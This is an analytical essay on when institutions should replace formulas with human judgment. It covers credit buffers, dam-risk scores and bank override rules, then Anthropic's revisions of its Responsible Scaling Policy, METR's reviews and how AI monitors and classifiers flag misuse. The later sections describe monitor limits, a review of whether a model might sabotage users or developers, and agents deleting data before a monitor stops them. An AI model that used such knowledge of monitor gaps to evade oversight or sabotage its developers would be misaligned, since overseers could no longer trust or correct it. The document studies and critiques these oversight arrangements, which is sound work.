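Between 2015 and 2023, European authorities set buffer rates that averaged 0.30 percent, compared with an average of 0.16 percent under the credit-gap guide. The two averages cover slightly different sets of countries and quarters, but they don't support the claim that discretion always leads to lower buffers.

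The average combines two very different groups. When the guide was at zero, countries with a positive neutral policy had a buffer of about 1.1 percent, and the others had about 0.08 percent. The second group also hardly reacted when the guide rose. A one-point increase in the guide was associated with an increase of just 0.01 points in the actual rate, or probably no more than about 0.06 allowing for the margin of error. These authorities behaved much as the inaction theory predicts.

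The authorities may still have been right to depart from the guide. Its signals could have been false alarms, and no crisis like 2008 occurred in the period to show whether the guide or their judgment was more accurate. Authorities quickly released buffers in March 2020, which banks welcomed, but the buffer is also meant to be released quickly in a crisis.

Authorities must publish their reasons every quarter, and these texts could provide a better test. Döme and Sigmund suggest analysing them to find out which indicators authorities rely on. If an authority cites the credit gap when it is negative but dismisses it as unreliable when it is positive, doubts about the formula are probably not its real reason for keeping the buffer at zero.

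## How can an institution tell a justified change from drift, and keep a useful signal?

An institution that wants to weaken a mechanical signal should be able to show four things: the signal failed on recent cases, the replacement does better on the same cases, the changes don't tend to suit the people making them, and the institution fixed the new procedure before an unwelcome result appeared. A change that meets all four conditions is probably justified, and one that meets none is almost certainly drift. Bank regulators already apply much of this test and make banks track how overrides turn out. However, most experiments on such arrangements concern sales forecasts, not risk ratings.

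### Checking a proposed change

Suppose a dam that scored only four points fails, and the dam agency proposes to replace its formula with a panel of engineers. One miss is weak evidence that the formula has become less accurate, because it misses about two in 20 failing dams even when it works as designed. The agency needs to compare the formula's hit rate and false positive rate over the last few years with its rates when it was new.

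The agency also has to find out how the panel would have done. Engineers could rate last year's dams from the files, but they may remember which ones needed repairs. A fairer test would have the panel rate every dam while the formula stays in force, then compare both sets of ratings with what inspections find. Only about 20 dams need emergency repairs each year, so a difference of one or two hits in a single year could be luck.

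The direction of the changes matters too. If the panel lowers the ratings of 40 state-owned dams and raises three, the state's repair budget may have influenced the panel. Or the formula may have overstated the risk of those dams, which inspections would reveal. In business forecasting, *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (2009) found that managers who raised a statistical forecast were much less likely to improve it than those who lowered it. Upward adjustments were also more often in the wrong direction, which suggests optimism.

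Timing is easiest to check because minutes and drafts have dates. A panel the agency proposed before the spring inspections is more credible than one it proposed a week after the dam above the capital got its sixth point.

Ofqual's switch to teachers' grades in 2020 fails every test, because nobody had compared the accuracy of the two methods, the change could only raise grades, and it came four days after the results. The government may still have had other good reasons to give way.

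Bank supervisors use a similar test. With a supervisor's permission, EU banks can use their own models to estimate how risky their loans are, and a lower estimate usually means that the bank needs less capital. Some banks later want to drop a model and use the regulators' standard risk weights instead. The ECB (2026), the euro area's central bank and main bank supervisor, tells these banks to document what has changed since they got permission and to compare the capital they would need under each method. If the switch would lower the requirement by more than a negligible amount, the bank must provide convincing evidence that this isn't its aim. It must also treat similar loans consistently, so it can't drop only the models with inconvenient results. These banks are replacing one formula with another, but a regulator could ask the same of a bank that wanted to replace a formula with a committee's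 judgment.

### Good reasons to retire a formula

**Decay** is the easiest to establish. *EBA's Guidelines on PD estimation, LGD estimation and treatment defaulted exposures* (2017), from the European Banking Authority, covers models that estimate how likely borrowers are to default and how much the bank loses when they do. At least once a year, banks must check whether a model still separates good borrowers from bad as well as it did when it was built. They choose the measures, the pass marks and the response to a failure in advance, and they must test all current loans, including kinds that the model's builders left out. A significant change in economic conditions calls for an extra review, so the bank need not wait for losses to accumulate.

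The share of alarms that prove right can fall even when the formula hasn't gotten worse. If the share of dams needing emergency repairs halved from 2 to 1 percent, and the formula distinguished those dams from the rest as well as before, the share of alarms that prove right would fall from 15.5 to about 8 percent. The agency should therefore look at the hit rate and false positive rate separately.

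Even when a formula has really become less accurate, that is usually a reason to re-estimate it rather than give its task to people. Until it is re-estimated, the EBA has banks add a safety margin to the estimates. Slow approval can keep an outdated formula in use, and A&O Shearman's *ECB streamlines how it supervises banks' internal models* (2026) reports one attempt to fix this. From 1 October 2026, banks could make major changes to their credit risk models soon after submitting a complete application.

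**Gaming** is the problem that Goodhart's law describes. A statistical pattern tends to break down once officials use it to control behaviour, because people start trying to change the measure itself. Dam owners who must pay for repairs after an alarm might tidy up a spillway just before the inspector arrives. Suppose 60 dams used to score five points, just below the alarm threshold, and one needed emergency repairs. A few years later, 110 dams score five and nine need repairs.

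That bunching below the threshold suggests gaming, but the agency can look for stronger evidence. If owners are gaming the score, the spillway rating should predict trouble less well than it used to, while the dam's age, which nobody can change, should predict it as well as ever. Unannounced inspections should also give worse ratings than scheduled ones. The agency could then make all its inspections unannounced and keep the formula. A panel wouldn't necessarily solve the problem, since owners can also tidy up for a panel or lobby its members.

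**A target that no longer matches the harm** is harder to notice, because the formula may still predict its old target well. The American algorithm that selected patients for extra help by predicting their costs had this fault. To find it, an institution has to record the harm it cares about today for past cases and check whether the old scores still rank those cases correctly. The EBA requires a similar check when the definition of default changes, since a bank may have built its model on data that used the old definition. If nobody has recorded the right outcome, an institution may have to rely on experts until it has enough data for a new formula.

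**Costs that the score leaves out** can also justify giving people more say. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* reports a large field experiment at a spare-parts chain where an algorithm managed the stock. The experiment tested whether merchants should be able to override the sales forecasts the algorithm used. Letting them override forecasts raised profits by an average of 4.92 percent compared with automation alone. The experiment also confirmed that more accurate forecasts don't necessarily bring higher profits, so a company that judged its merchants on accuracy alone could misjudge them.

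Officials can use unrecorded harms to excuse almost any override, though. To show that these harms justify an override, an institution needs to state in advance how bad each kind of mistake is, then add up the harm from each procedure's mistakes on the same cases.

### How bank rules handle overrides

The EBA's guidelines let bank staff apply judgment to a model's qualitative inputs, override any input, or override the final rating. The bank's policy must limit how far staff can lower an estimate of risk, but not how far they can raise it. The bank records the size, reason and date of every override, and who made and approved it. Where possible, staff pick the reason from a fixed list.

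The bank also sets a maximum override rate for each model and must act if staff exceed it. If overrides are frequent, the bank must improve the model. This requirement is sensible, since frequent overrides show either that the formula is missing something or that staff don't trust it.

The bank must regularly compare the model's accuracy before and after staff override its results. If the overrides make it significantly less accurate, the bank must correct how staff use them. EU law also requires the bank to analyze loan outcomes separately for each person responsible for overrides. Similar rules exist elsewhere. For example, the Central Bank of Bahrain (2008) tells banks to track the performance of overridden ratings separately.

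The one-sided limit suits banks better than it would suit courts. Banks gain from risk ratings that are too low, so regulators restrict downward changes. A needlessly high rating mainly makes the bank hold some extra capital. Probation officers already tend to raise risk levels, and this made predictions worse in most of the studies that measured the effect. A rule that left officers free to raise them would protect officers from blame but put more people under close supervision for no good reason.

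These override rules don't require banks to publish the before-and-after comparisons, so outsiders can't tell whether the rules have made ratings more accurate. The argument for the rules is based on the incentives they address.

### An audit of 200 overrides

Suppose the dam agency lets its engineers cancel alarms and audits the results after ten years. The formula raised 1,160 alarms, of which 180 were for dams that needed emergency repairs and 980 were false. Engineers cancelled 200 of these alarms. The agency still sent inspectors to those dams, and they found that 170 were sound and 30 needed emergency repairs.

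The formula was wrong in 85 percent of these 200 cases and the engineers in 15 percent, but this doesn't show that the engineers had better judgment. Most of the formula's alarms are false, so anyone who cancels alarms will usually be right. Of the 960 alarms the engineers did not cancel, 810 (84 percent) were also false. The table shows the expected results of two other ways of cancelling 200 alarms, assuming that 400 alarms had the minimum score of six and that only 20 of those were genuine.

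| How the agency picks 200 alarms to cancel | False alarms cancelled | Dams in need of repair missed |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers choose | 170 | 30 |
| A lottery | 169 | 31 |
| A lottery among alarms with six points | 190 | 10 |

The engineers did no better than chance at choosing which alarms to cancel. If the agency had cancelled the alarms with the lowest scores instead, it could have avoided 20 more needless visits and missed only a third as many dangerous dams. The raw error rates don't show any of this.

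The agency might still learn something by comparing dams with the same score. The engineers may have cancelled alarms at many high-scoring dams but picked the safest of them. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, by Alur, Raghavan and Shah, proposes a test of whether experts can distinguish between cases that an algorithm can't tell apart. If dams with identical records needed repairs less often when an engineer had cancelled the alarm, the engineer probably knew something that the record left out.

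Audits of graded ratings need a comparison group too. Suppose a bank's formula puts a group of borrowers at a 4 percent risk of default, managers lower this to 1 percent, and 2.5 percent default. A bank that asked the EBA about its guidelines described this pattern as a sign that overrides were distorting the estimates. The managers seem to have been right to lower the estimate, but to have lowered it too far. Borrowers whom the managers left at 4 percent would show whether the managers had picked out safer borrowers. If 2.5 percent of those borrowers also defaulted, the formula was too harsh on both groups, and the borrowers the managers chose were no safer than the rest.

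Two hundred cases also give only a rough estimate of the engineers' true miss rate, which could be anywhere from about 10 to 20 percent, allowing for chance. If ten engineers had each cancelled 20 alarms, each would have missed three dangerous dams on average, but anything from none to six could easily be luck. An audit of individuals can reveal someone who always overrides in the same direction much sooner than it can reveal someone who predicts badly.

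Inspecting a probation case afterwards can't show whether an officer was right to override the formula, because closer supervision may itself prevent a crime. The agency could instead grant a random half of officers' override requests and apply the formula to the rest. Comparing the two groups would show what the overrides achieve, but this lottery is defensible only while the agency doesn't know which method is better.

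### Ways to keep both the formula and the experts

Most tests of combined procedures come from companies that forecast demand, where staff adjust a statistical forecast much as officials override a score. In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets analysed about 147,000 such forecasts from six studies. Adjustments typically improved accuracy for just over half of the products, which leaves plenty of room for a better procedure.

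**Recording the formula's result before any discussion** keeps a panel from forgetting it. *Improving the voluntary integration of statistical forecasts and judgment* (2000) reports the closest test, an experiment in which forecasts became more accurate when the statistical forecast was the default and people had to ask explicitly to change it. A default does more than a written record, so the experiment doesn't show that recording alone helps. Panel members who see the formula's result first may also stick too closely to it. They could write down their own ratings before seeing it, which would give the institution two independent assessments to compare.

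**Requiring written reasons** has better support. In the same experiment, accuracy improved when people had to record a reason for changing the forecast. *Restrictiveness and guidance in support systems* (Goodwin, Fildes and colleagues, 2011) adds that this reduced unnecessary changes without discouraging useful ones. Simply asking people whether they wanted to adjust the forecast also reduced unnecessary changes. But these were sales forecasts in a laboratory, and an official who makes the same override every day may learn to write a stock reason.

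**Tracking the later accuracy of overrides** has some support from a study of working forecasters. Legerstee and Franses (2011), in *Do experts' SKU forecasts improve after feedback?*, studied 21 managers who forecast sales of a pharmaceutical company's products in 21 countries. The managers had been changing more than 99 percent of the formula's forecasts, usually upwards. In September 2007, they received feedback on how they had been adjusting the forecasts and how accurate the results were. Over the next three months, their adjustments became smaller relative to the forecasts. Their average errors had been larger than the formula's by 1.8 percent of actual sales. This gap fell to 0.2 percent, although this drop could have been due to chance.

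The managers also received training on the statistical program, and every group got feedback, so we can't tell how much the feedback helped. After the training and feedback, they still changed more than 98 percent of the forecasts and were no more accurate than the formula on average.

No study has directly tested how **capping the share of overrides** affects accuracy. The earlier experiments found only that people use a model more readily when they can sometimes overrule it than when they never can. Goodwin and colleagues tested a different restriction, a ban on small adjustments. In their experiment, 130 business students forecast a product's sales for 41 months, using a formula that didn't account for special promotions. The ban reduced needless changes but also discouraged useful ones, and students often got round it by making a bigger change. After hearing a rumour about next month's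 sales, they enlarged two-thirds of the adjustments that the ban blocked, and 79 percent of the enlarged changes failed to improve the forecast.

Students under the ban had an average error of 27.1 percent of underlying demand, against 23.4 percent for students without the ban and 22.4 percent for the untouched formula. Measured against actual sales, which include random variation, the ban made almost no difference. The ban clearly didn't help. A cap on the number of overrides could also backfire. An engineer with no cancellations left might have to ignore a real broken-leg case, while one with several left in December might use them up. The EBA's version avoids some of this because exceeding the maximum triggers a response from the bank but doesn't automatically block the next override.

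**Publishing both ratings** would let outsiders check who was right and whom the overrides favoured. The argument for it is strong, especially for the debt framework, but no comparable experiment has tested how publication affects accuracy. Publication would probably raise the penalty for ignoring a correct alarm, which could make officials follow the formula even when they have good reason not to. In a milder version, banks that use different risk estimates for internal decisions and for capital requirements must report both to senior managers.

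**Feeding experts' observations into the formula** uses what they know while leaving the weighing to a fixed rule. The spare parts experiment supports a version of this, since the merchants changed the algorithm's inputs, not its stock decisions. The result depends heavily on what the institution asks experts to provide. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* starts from the hypothesis that people average their own prediction with the algorithm's, giving each the same weight every time, even when they know something extra. An engineer who puts a dam's risk at 30 percent when the formula gives 10 percent would then settle on 20, whether the engineer had seen a fresh crack or just had a hunch.

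*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proposes asking experts how much the formula's prediction should change because of information they have that it lacks. The formula then uses the answer as an input. The engineer who saw the crack might answer "up 20 points", and the engineer with the hunch should answer "zero". The paper proves that, in a simplified model where people make random errors, this question leads to more accurate predictions than asking for a complete forecast. Real engineers may find it hard to separate what the formula already includes from what only they have seen.

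When staff keep overriding a formula for the same reason, the institution can add the relevant information to the formula. The bank that questioned the EBA suggested reviewing common override reasons whenever it builds a new model, so that some overrides become unnecessary. If engineers keep cancelling alarms because of faulty seepage gauges, for example, the dam agency can record the date of each gauge's last test and have the formula give less weight to readings from gauges that haven't been tested recently.

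## Have AI companies replaced capability thresholds with judgment?

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has largely replaced capability thresholds with judgment. Under its 2023 policy, the results of specified tests determined which safeguards a model needed. By 2026, its staff were weighing many kinds of evidence in written reports, and the chief executive and one other official decided how to respond. But nobody had shown that the tests predicted real harm, so Anthropic may not have given up a better-performing signal. According to Anthropic (2026), OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its own. We can't infer from Anthropic's history whether they have since made the same change.

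### How a threshold was meant to work

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards. For example, Anthropic has a threshold for models that could significantly help someone with a basic technical education make biological or chemical weapons. Models that cross this threshold need better filters against dangerous requests and better protection against theft.

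A developer can't safely measure this ability by watching people try to build weapons, so it tests related knowledge and skills. In a fully mechanical system, staff would give every model the same tests at fixed intervals and compare its score with a mark chosen beforehand. If a model reached the mark, the developer would have to hold it back until the stricter safeguards were ready.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, came fairly close to a mechanical rule. It grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with ASL-3 stricter than ASL-2 and the levels above ASL-3 largely undefined. Staff had to test models every three months and leave a safety margin, because models improve between tests. The margin was a factor of six in effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with gains in algorithmic efficiency. If effective compute grew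 ninefold a year, a model just below the warning threshold would take about ten months to use up the margin, so the next round of tests should catch it in time.

The IMF and World Bank can compare their debt thresholds with past debt crises, but Anthropic had no past AI catastrophes to learn from, so it based its thresholds on arguments about what might be dangerous.

### Version 2 made the tests advisory

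Anthropic's October 2024 *Responsible Scaling Policy* kept the central commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. But staff no longer had to rely on tests specified in advance, and now had to argue from whatever evidence seemed best that a model was far enough below each threshold. Anthropic made this change because fixed tests might miss new dangers or set off alarms too early, and because its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one.

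The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows that the second version removed or loosened many of the first version's numbers. The maximum time between full assessments doubled to six months, and an informal estimate of how quickly models would improve replaced the sixfold margin. Under the first version, a model that could copy itself and keep running without human help would have automatically triggered stricter safeguards, but under the second it only prompted more tests and faster preparation.

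Anthropic had just reviewed its compliance with the first version. According to Anthropic (2026), it had finished one round of tests three days late, left out some basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, and not designed the tests in one area to establish the sixfold margin. It then relaxed the rules on timing and margins. Loosening rules it had just broken warrants some suspicion, but the lapses were small and Anthropic reported them itself.

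Version 2 therefore made the tests advisory. But it was stricter than a pass mark in one respect, because if staff couldn't show that a model was below a threshold, they had to treat it as if it might be above. Under this rule, Anthropic introduced ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution in May 2025, when it could no longer make a strong case that the risk from biological weapons was low.

The reason was saturation, which means that models score so high on a test that it can no longer rule out an ability. Anthropic's models passed most of the biology tests that staff could run quickly. Passing didn't show that the models were dangerous either, because someone who knows the right facts may still fail in the laboratory. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

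Anthropic also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard that month. The standard had already excluded attacks by employees working for the most sophisticated foreign states. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect on 14 May, excluded all sophisticated insiders. The company argued that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting past the filters, and that few employees could steal a model. The argument is plausible, but Anthropic relaxed the requirement in the same month it had to start meeting it.

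### A survey of 16 employees

By February 2026, the tests of whether models could do AI research by themselves had become saturated. Anthropic had to decide whether its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. If it could, Anthropic's policy required a written case identifying the main risks from a model that pursued the wrong goals and explaining how the company had reduced them.

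The non-profit evaluator METR examined Anthropic's reasoning a few months later. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that most of the relevant tests were saturated, so the finding rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The survey's most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

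Eleven of the 16 employees chose that answer. Anthropic contacted the other five again and concluded that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for counting this missing answer as a "no", and expected the company to correct it.

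Even if all 16 employees had clearly answered "under 50 percent," Anthropic would have learned little about the risk, because an employee who put the chance at 1 percent and one who put it at 45 percent had to choose the same option. If all 16 had seen a 40 percent chance that the model would soon meet the threshold, Anthropic could still have reported that nobody believed the model met it.

The follow-up created another problem because Anthropic contacted only the people whose answers implied higher risk. If some employees misread the question in ways that overstated the model's capabilities and others in ways that understated them, these conversations would correct only the overstatements. METR saw summaries of the conversations and found no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, but employees may still feel some pressure when their employer asks them to explain an inconvenient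 answer.

The survey's wording may also have influenced employees. They read at the start that the survey was a main input for ruling the higher safety level in or out, and the key question was in a table about abilities "we don't expect to see". METR also doubted that people can accurately judge how AI affects their own work, especially with a model they have barely used.

A survey can be mechanical, like the Apgar score, if a fixed rule combines the answers. If Anthropic had decided beforehand that four answers above the lowest option would cross the threshold, the five original answers would have been enough. That rule might have raised a false alarm, but Anthropic couldn't have reversed the result by talking to employees individually.

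### Right answer, weak evidence

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. But it judged the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate, and wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only that evidence. METR based its agreement on its own tests of the model and on the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated any dangerous field of research.

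That second piece of evidence is good but came too late to help with the decision to release the model. A threshold should warn a developer before it deploys a dangerous model, and a few months without incidents afterwards can only show that the developer was right or lucky. METR (2026) relied on the same kind of evidence in its review of a separate Anthropic report on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developers. METR rated the risk "very low but not negligible", found several supporting claims weak, and would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without major incidents.

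METR also pointed out that Anthropic's argument had a gap, which a better survey wouldn't have filled. An AI system could speed up research to a dangerous pace without replacing researchers, for example by writing all the code, running the experiments and analysing the results while people chose the questions.

Anthropic had the right to veto publication of METR's review but didn't use it, and it requested no redactions. METR said it wanted to limit such rights to redactions in future. A review is a weaker check if the company can suppress it, although in this case the criticism was published.

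### Version 3 and the end of the automatic pause

On 24 February 2026, two weeks after announcing that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, Anthropic replaced its whole *Responsible Scaling Policy* with version 3.0 (2026). The new version separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the industry should do. The thresholds remain, but the strictest safeguards attached to them are now recommendations that Anthropic can't promise to follow by itself.

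| | Version 1 (2023) | Version 2 (2024) | Version 3 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How staff assess a model | Tests specified in advance | An argument that it is far enough below the threshold | A report on abilities, safeguards and overall risk |
| What crossing a threshold leads to | Required safeguards | Required safeguards | Company plans and recommendations for the industry |
| What happens if safeguards are inadequate | No training or release | No training or release | A required delay only in certain situations involving competitors |

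Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether the report is adequate and what to do about its findings. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company, must approve the report only if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that other developers' models are dangerous too.

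The policy still requires delays for models that can dramatically speed up AI research in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has good safeguards, and its own are worse. In either case, staff have to judge what rival companies are doing, and Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that they will often lack the information to do so. Anthropic may also choose to pause at any time.

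External review is required only if a report covers a model above the AI research threshold and leaves out so much that outsiders can't assess its conclusions. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to request a review. The blogger thezvi (2026) noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust hadn't requested one for the August report and urged it to do so next time. Anthropic has invited METR to review parts of its reports before it was required to.

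### Karnofsky's case for flexibility

Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of such policies, led Anthropic's work on version 3. He mainly argues that the old policy distorted Anthropic's assessments of its models. If staff found that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, Anthropic would have had to pause or slow down, possibly for years, because it had no realistic way to provide the required security in time. Karnofsky expected this to harm the company greatly with little benefit to the public. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track. He thinks Anthropic's decisions were still reasonable, but he didn't want the people who assessed risk to work under that pressure.

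We would expect a dam owner to face the same pressure if he rated his own spillway and had to close the dam at a score of six points. Removing the closure rule would make it easier for him to rate honestly, but the rating would also matter less. The authorities could instead keep the rule and send an independent inspector. Karnofsky's account is therefore at least as good an argument for outside assessment as for weaker consequences. He does favour outside review, but thinks suitable reviewers are hard to find and the process is still experimental.

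Karnofsky has other reasons for wanting fewer fixed commitments. One is that the higher safeguards were based on an abstract view of what would make AI safe rather than on what a company could achieve. Anthropic cites a RAND study that calls security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible". Karnofsky thinks ambitious but achievable goals work better, and gives the ASL-3 filters as an example. Making the filters hard to get around required many teams to cooperate, which he believes would not have happened without the policy.

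He also thinks there is a wide gap between the point where a company can no longer show that its models are safe and the point where it can convince others that they are dangerous. A company that paused in that gap might seem to be raising a false alarm, and its competitors would carry on.

Critics replied that people wanted rigid commitments because they expected companies to make bad decisions under commercial pressure. A vague policy makes it easier for companies to convince themselves that going ahead is fine. Some feared that Anthropic was encouraging a race to the bottom by openly giving up a commitment before any competitor did. Others asked what a commitment was worth if the company could revise it. One critic had expected Anthropic to weaken its promises and was more troubled that Karnofsky seemed to be avoiding responsibility for the lack of government regulation.

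Karnofsky answers that changing the policy took about a year of hard work, so Anthropic can't simply drop a commitment when it becomes inconvenient. He also thinks it was more honest to change the policy early than to keep a promise he expected the company to break at the last moment. But he concedes that a company with the freedom to do the right thing could also do nothing. He hopes outsiders will compare companies' actual risk reports and put pressure on those whose reports are poor, though that depends on what the companies let outsiders see.

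### A threshold that kept changing

The threshold for AI research shows how hard it is to write a rule for something nobody has seen. In February 2026, version 3.0 set it at the point where a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. Readers asked whether this meant doubling the pace of progress or the productivity of researchers. In April, version 3.1 clarified that it meant the pace of progress.

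In the July version's example, models normally gain a factor of 9 in effective compute each year, so two years of progress gives a factor of 81. The threshold requires something like that 81-fold gain in a single year. The doubling must also plausibly come from AI doing research, not from more staff or chips, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress. A model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost would also cross the threshold.

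The July revision also excluded cases in which AI only offsets a slowdown. Suppose a chip shortage would have halved the rate of progress, but AI tools doubled it again. Progress continues at its old speed, so the threshold isn't met, even though AI has made research twice as fast as it would otherwise have been. Anthropic wanted the threshold to mark the start of runaway acceleration, and in this case progress might just stay steady. The reasoning is sound, but it means AI can have a very large effect on research without meeting the threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the new definition among the changes to the policy.

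That revision to the threshold's definition took effect on 8 July, and the August report covered Anthropic's models as of 15 July, a week later. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from those models was low but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public version put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2", while METR calculated 1.97 from figures in the private version. The cutoff was 2, so an error of 1.5 percent in METR's estimate would change the result. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read METR's findings and concluded that it had.

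Outsiders can't easily settle this disagreement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because publishing it might help other developers speed up. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk. It also found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it wouldn't necessarily have produced agreement.

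### What happened when the threshold was met

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. According to Zinner, the company based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. The day before, it wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold by itself.

Judgment gave the earlier warning here, because progress can be measured only after the research that caused it. Anthropic admitted in an earlier version of the filing that it had noticed a previous acceleration only after it happened. A rule that waited for the measured rate to reach 2 would have repeated that mistake. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are becoming harder to measure, which makes the problem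 worse.

The announcement also fits Karnofsky's prediction that Anthropic would find it easier to be honest once a finding no longer forced it to stop. But we can't tell what the company would have announced under the old policy, and the change that made such a finding easier to announce also meant that it committed the company to less. Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold, and its public case depended on forecasts that outsiders couldn't check. Anthropic (2026) still listed the July version as its current policy on 2 December.

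*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the delay would last six weeks and that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, might extend it in January if progress was unsatisfactory. The pause shows that a company can delay a model without a fixed rule requiring it. However, the pause is much less than the old policy might have required, and Amodei, who decides when it ends, runs the company that is losing sales because of it.

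### Was this drift?

The four-part test for telling a justified change from drift gives a mixed result. Anthropic had good evidence that its tests were failing, because they were saturated and no longer separated safe models from dangerous ones. But a saturated test can't show that a model is safe, so a strict rule would trigger a warning for every new model. Under version 2, that should have meant extra safeguards until someone devised a better test. The biology tests did lead to extra safeguards in 2025. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic instead asked its staff and used their answers to conclude that the model was below the threshold.

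No one compared the old tests with the new reports on the same models. It would have been difficult, because if no model has caused a catastrophe, there is no way to calculate what share of catastrophes each method catches. A committee that declared every model safe would have a perfect record until the first disaster. False alarms are hard to count too. If a company adds safeguards after a warning, it is hard to tell whether the model would have caused harm without them, just as it is hard to tell whether a repaired dam would have failed.

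Most of the changes favored Anthropic. The company removed an automatic trigger in 2024, narrowed its security standard in 2025 and dropped its unilateral commitment to pause in 2026. However, it also applied the ASL-3 safeguards without proof that they were needed, and it declared the research threshold met before its released models had clearly crossed it. Both decisions were cautious and burdened the company, so it has not used judgment only to avoid restrictions.

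The survey has the worst timing, because Anthropic questioned the five employees after seeing their answers. Version 3 has better timing, since Anthropic adopted it before finding that any model had crossed the higher thresholds. But Karnofsky wanted the change made soon partly because Anthropic's leaders thought the company might reach those thresholds within two years.

Anthropic's change was a drift toward judgment, because nobody had shown that people would do better than the rule. The rule had no validated record either, so this isn't a clear case of abandoning a better-performing signal. Judgment is more flexible than the rule and harder for outsiders to check.

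Anthropic could have started to build a record of its employees' forecasting accuracy with little effort. The survey asked what Opus 4.6 would be able to do within three months, and by May staff could have compared the answers with what had happened. METR recommended letting employees give any percentage, or at least adding an option such as "under 1 percent". An answer of "under 50 percent" is too vague for a Brier score, but with exact percentages Anthropic could have calculated one for each person and given more weight to the best forecasters next time.

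## Will automated monitoring of AI give way to expert review?

Expert review will probably not replace automated monitoring for routine work. AI systems handle far more interactions than people could read, so software will keep picking out the suspicious ones. The experts whom AI companies let in during late 2026 are instead checking whether the companies' monitors and safety tests work. Staff inside a company could still quietly start relying on their own judgment, for example by raising a cut-off or no longer reading alerts.

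Monitors have one advantage over capability thresholds, in that a company can keep a record of what its monitor caught and missed. This is possible because misuse of AI systems and misbehavior by them are rare but do occur.

### From score to alarm

In most monitors, software reads an interaction and scores how suspicious it looks. A score above the cut-off raises an alarm, which may block the request, stop the AI system or put the case in a queue. People then look at some of the queued cases.

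Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, has misuse classifiers that screen for dangerous requests on topics such as cybersecurity and biology. According to the model's system card (Anthropic, 2026), when a classifier triggers in one of Anthropic's apps, a less capable model answers instead and the app notifies the user. Developers who connect their own software to the model get a refusal by default, which includes the category of the problem.

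Anomaly detectors look for behaviour that departs from what is normal or intended. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a similar system for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. When an agent does something consequential, such as deleting data, the monitor checks whether the agent has understood its instructions. This check happens after the action, so the data may already be gone when the monitor stops the agent. OpenAI warns customers that the monitor can miss problems and flag legitimate work, and that a flag means only that someone should review what the agent did. The monitor can stop some conversations, only sends alerts about others, and does not check requests made through the Chat Completions interface.

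Automated behavioural audits mostly happen before a model's release. One AI model plays the user in many invented situations, and another grades how the tested model behaved. People can then concentrate on the transcripts with the worst grades. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 includes an audit of this kind.

A classifier with fixed weights and a fixed cut-off is a mechanical signal. A language model that assesses a transcript fits the definition less well, because its answer may change on a second run and nobody has written down how it weighs the evidence. Jotautaitė (2026) writes in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* that monitors built from developers' own models are now the main oversight of agents working inside AI companies. Some of the move from rules to judgment may therefore have already happened, with a machine doing the judging.

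### A million interactions a day

Suppose an AI company handles a million interactions a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its monitor catches 90 percent of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It raises 90 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is correct. If a reviewer can check 100 alarms a day, the company needs 101 reviewers to check them all.

The table shows what happens at other base rates.

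| Harmful interactions a day | Correct alarms | False alarms | Reviewers needed | Alarms read per harmful case found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 900 | 9,990 | 109 | 12 |
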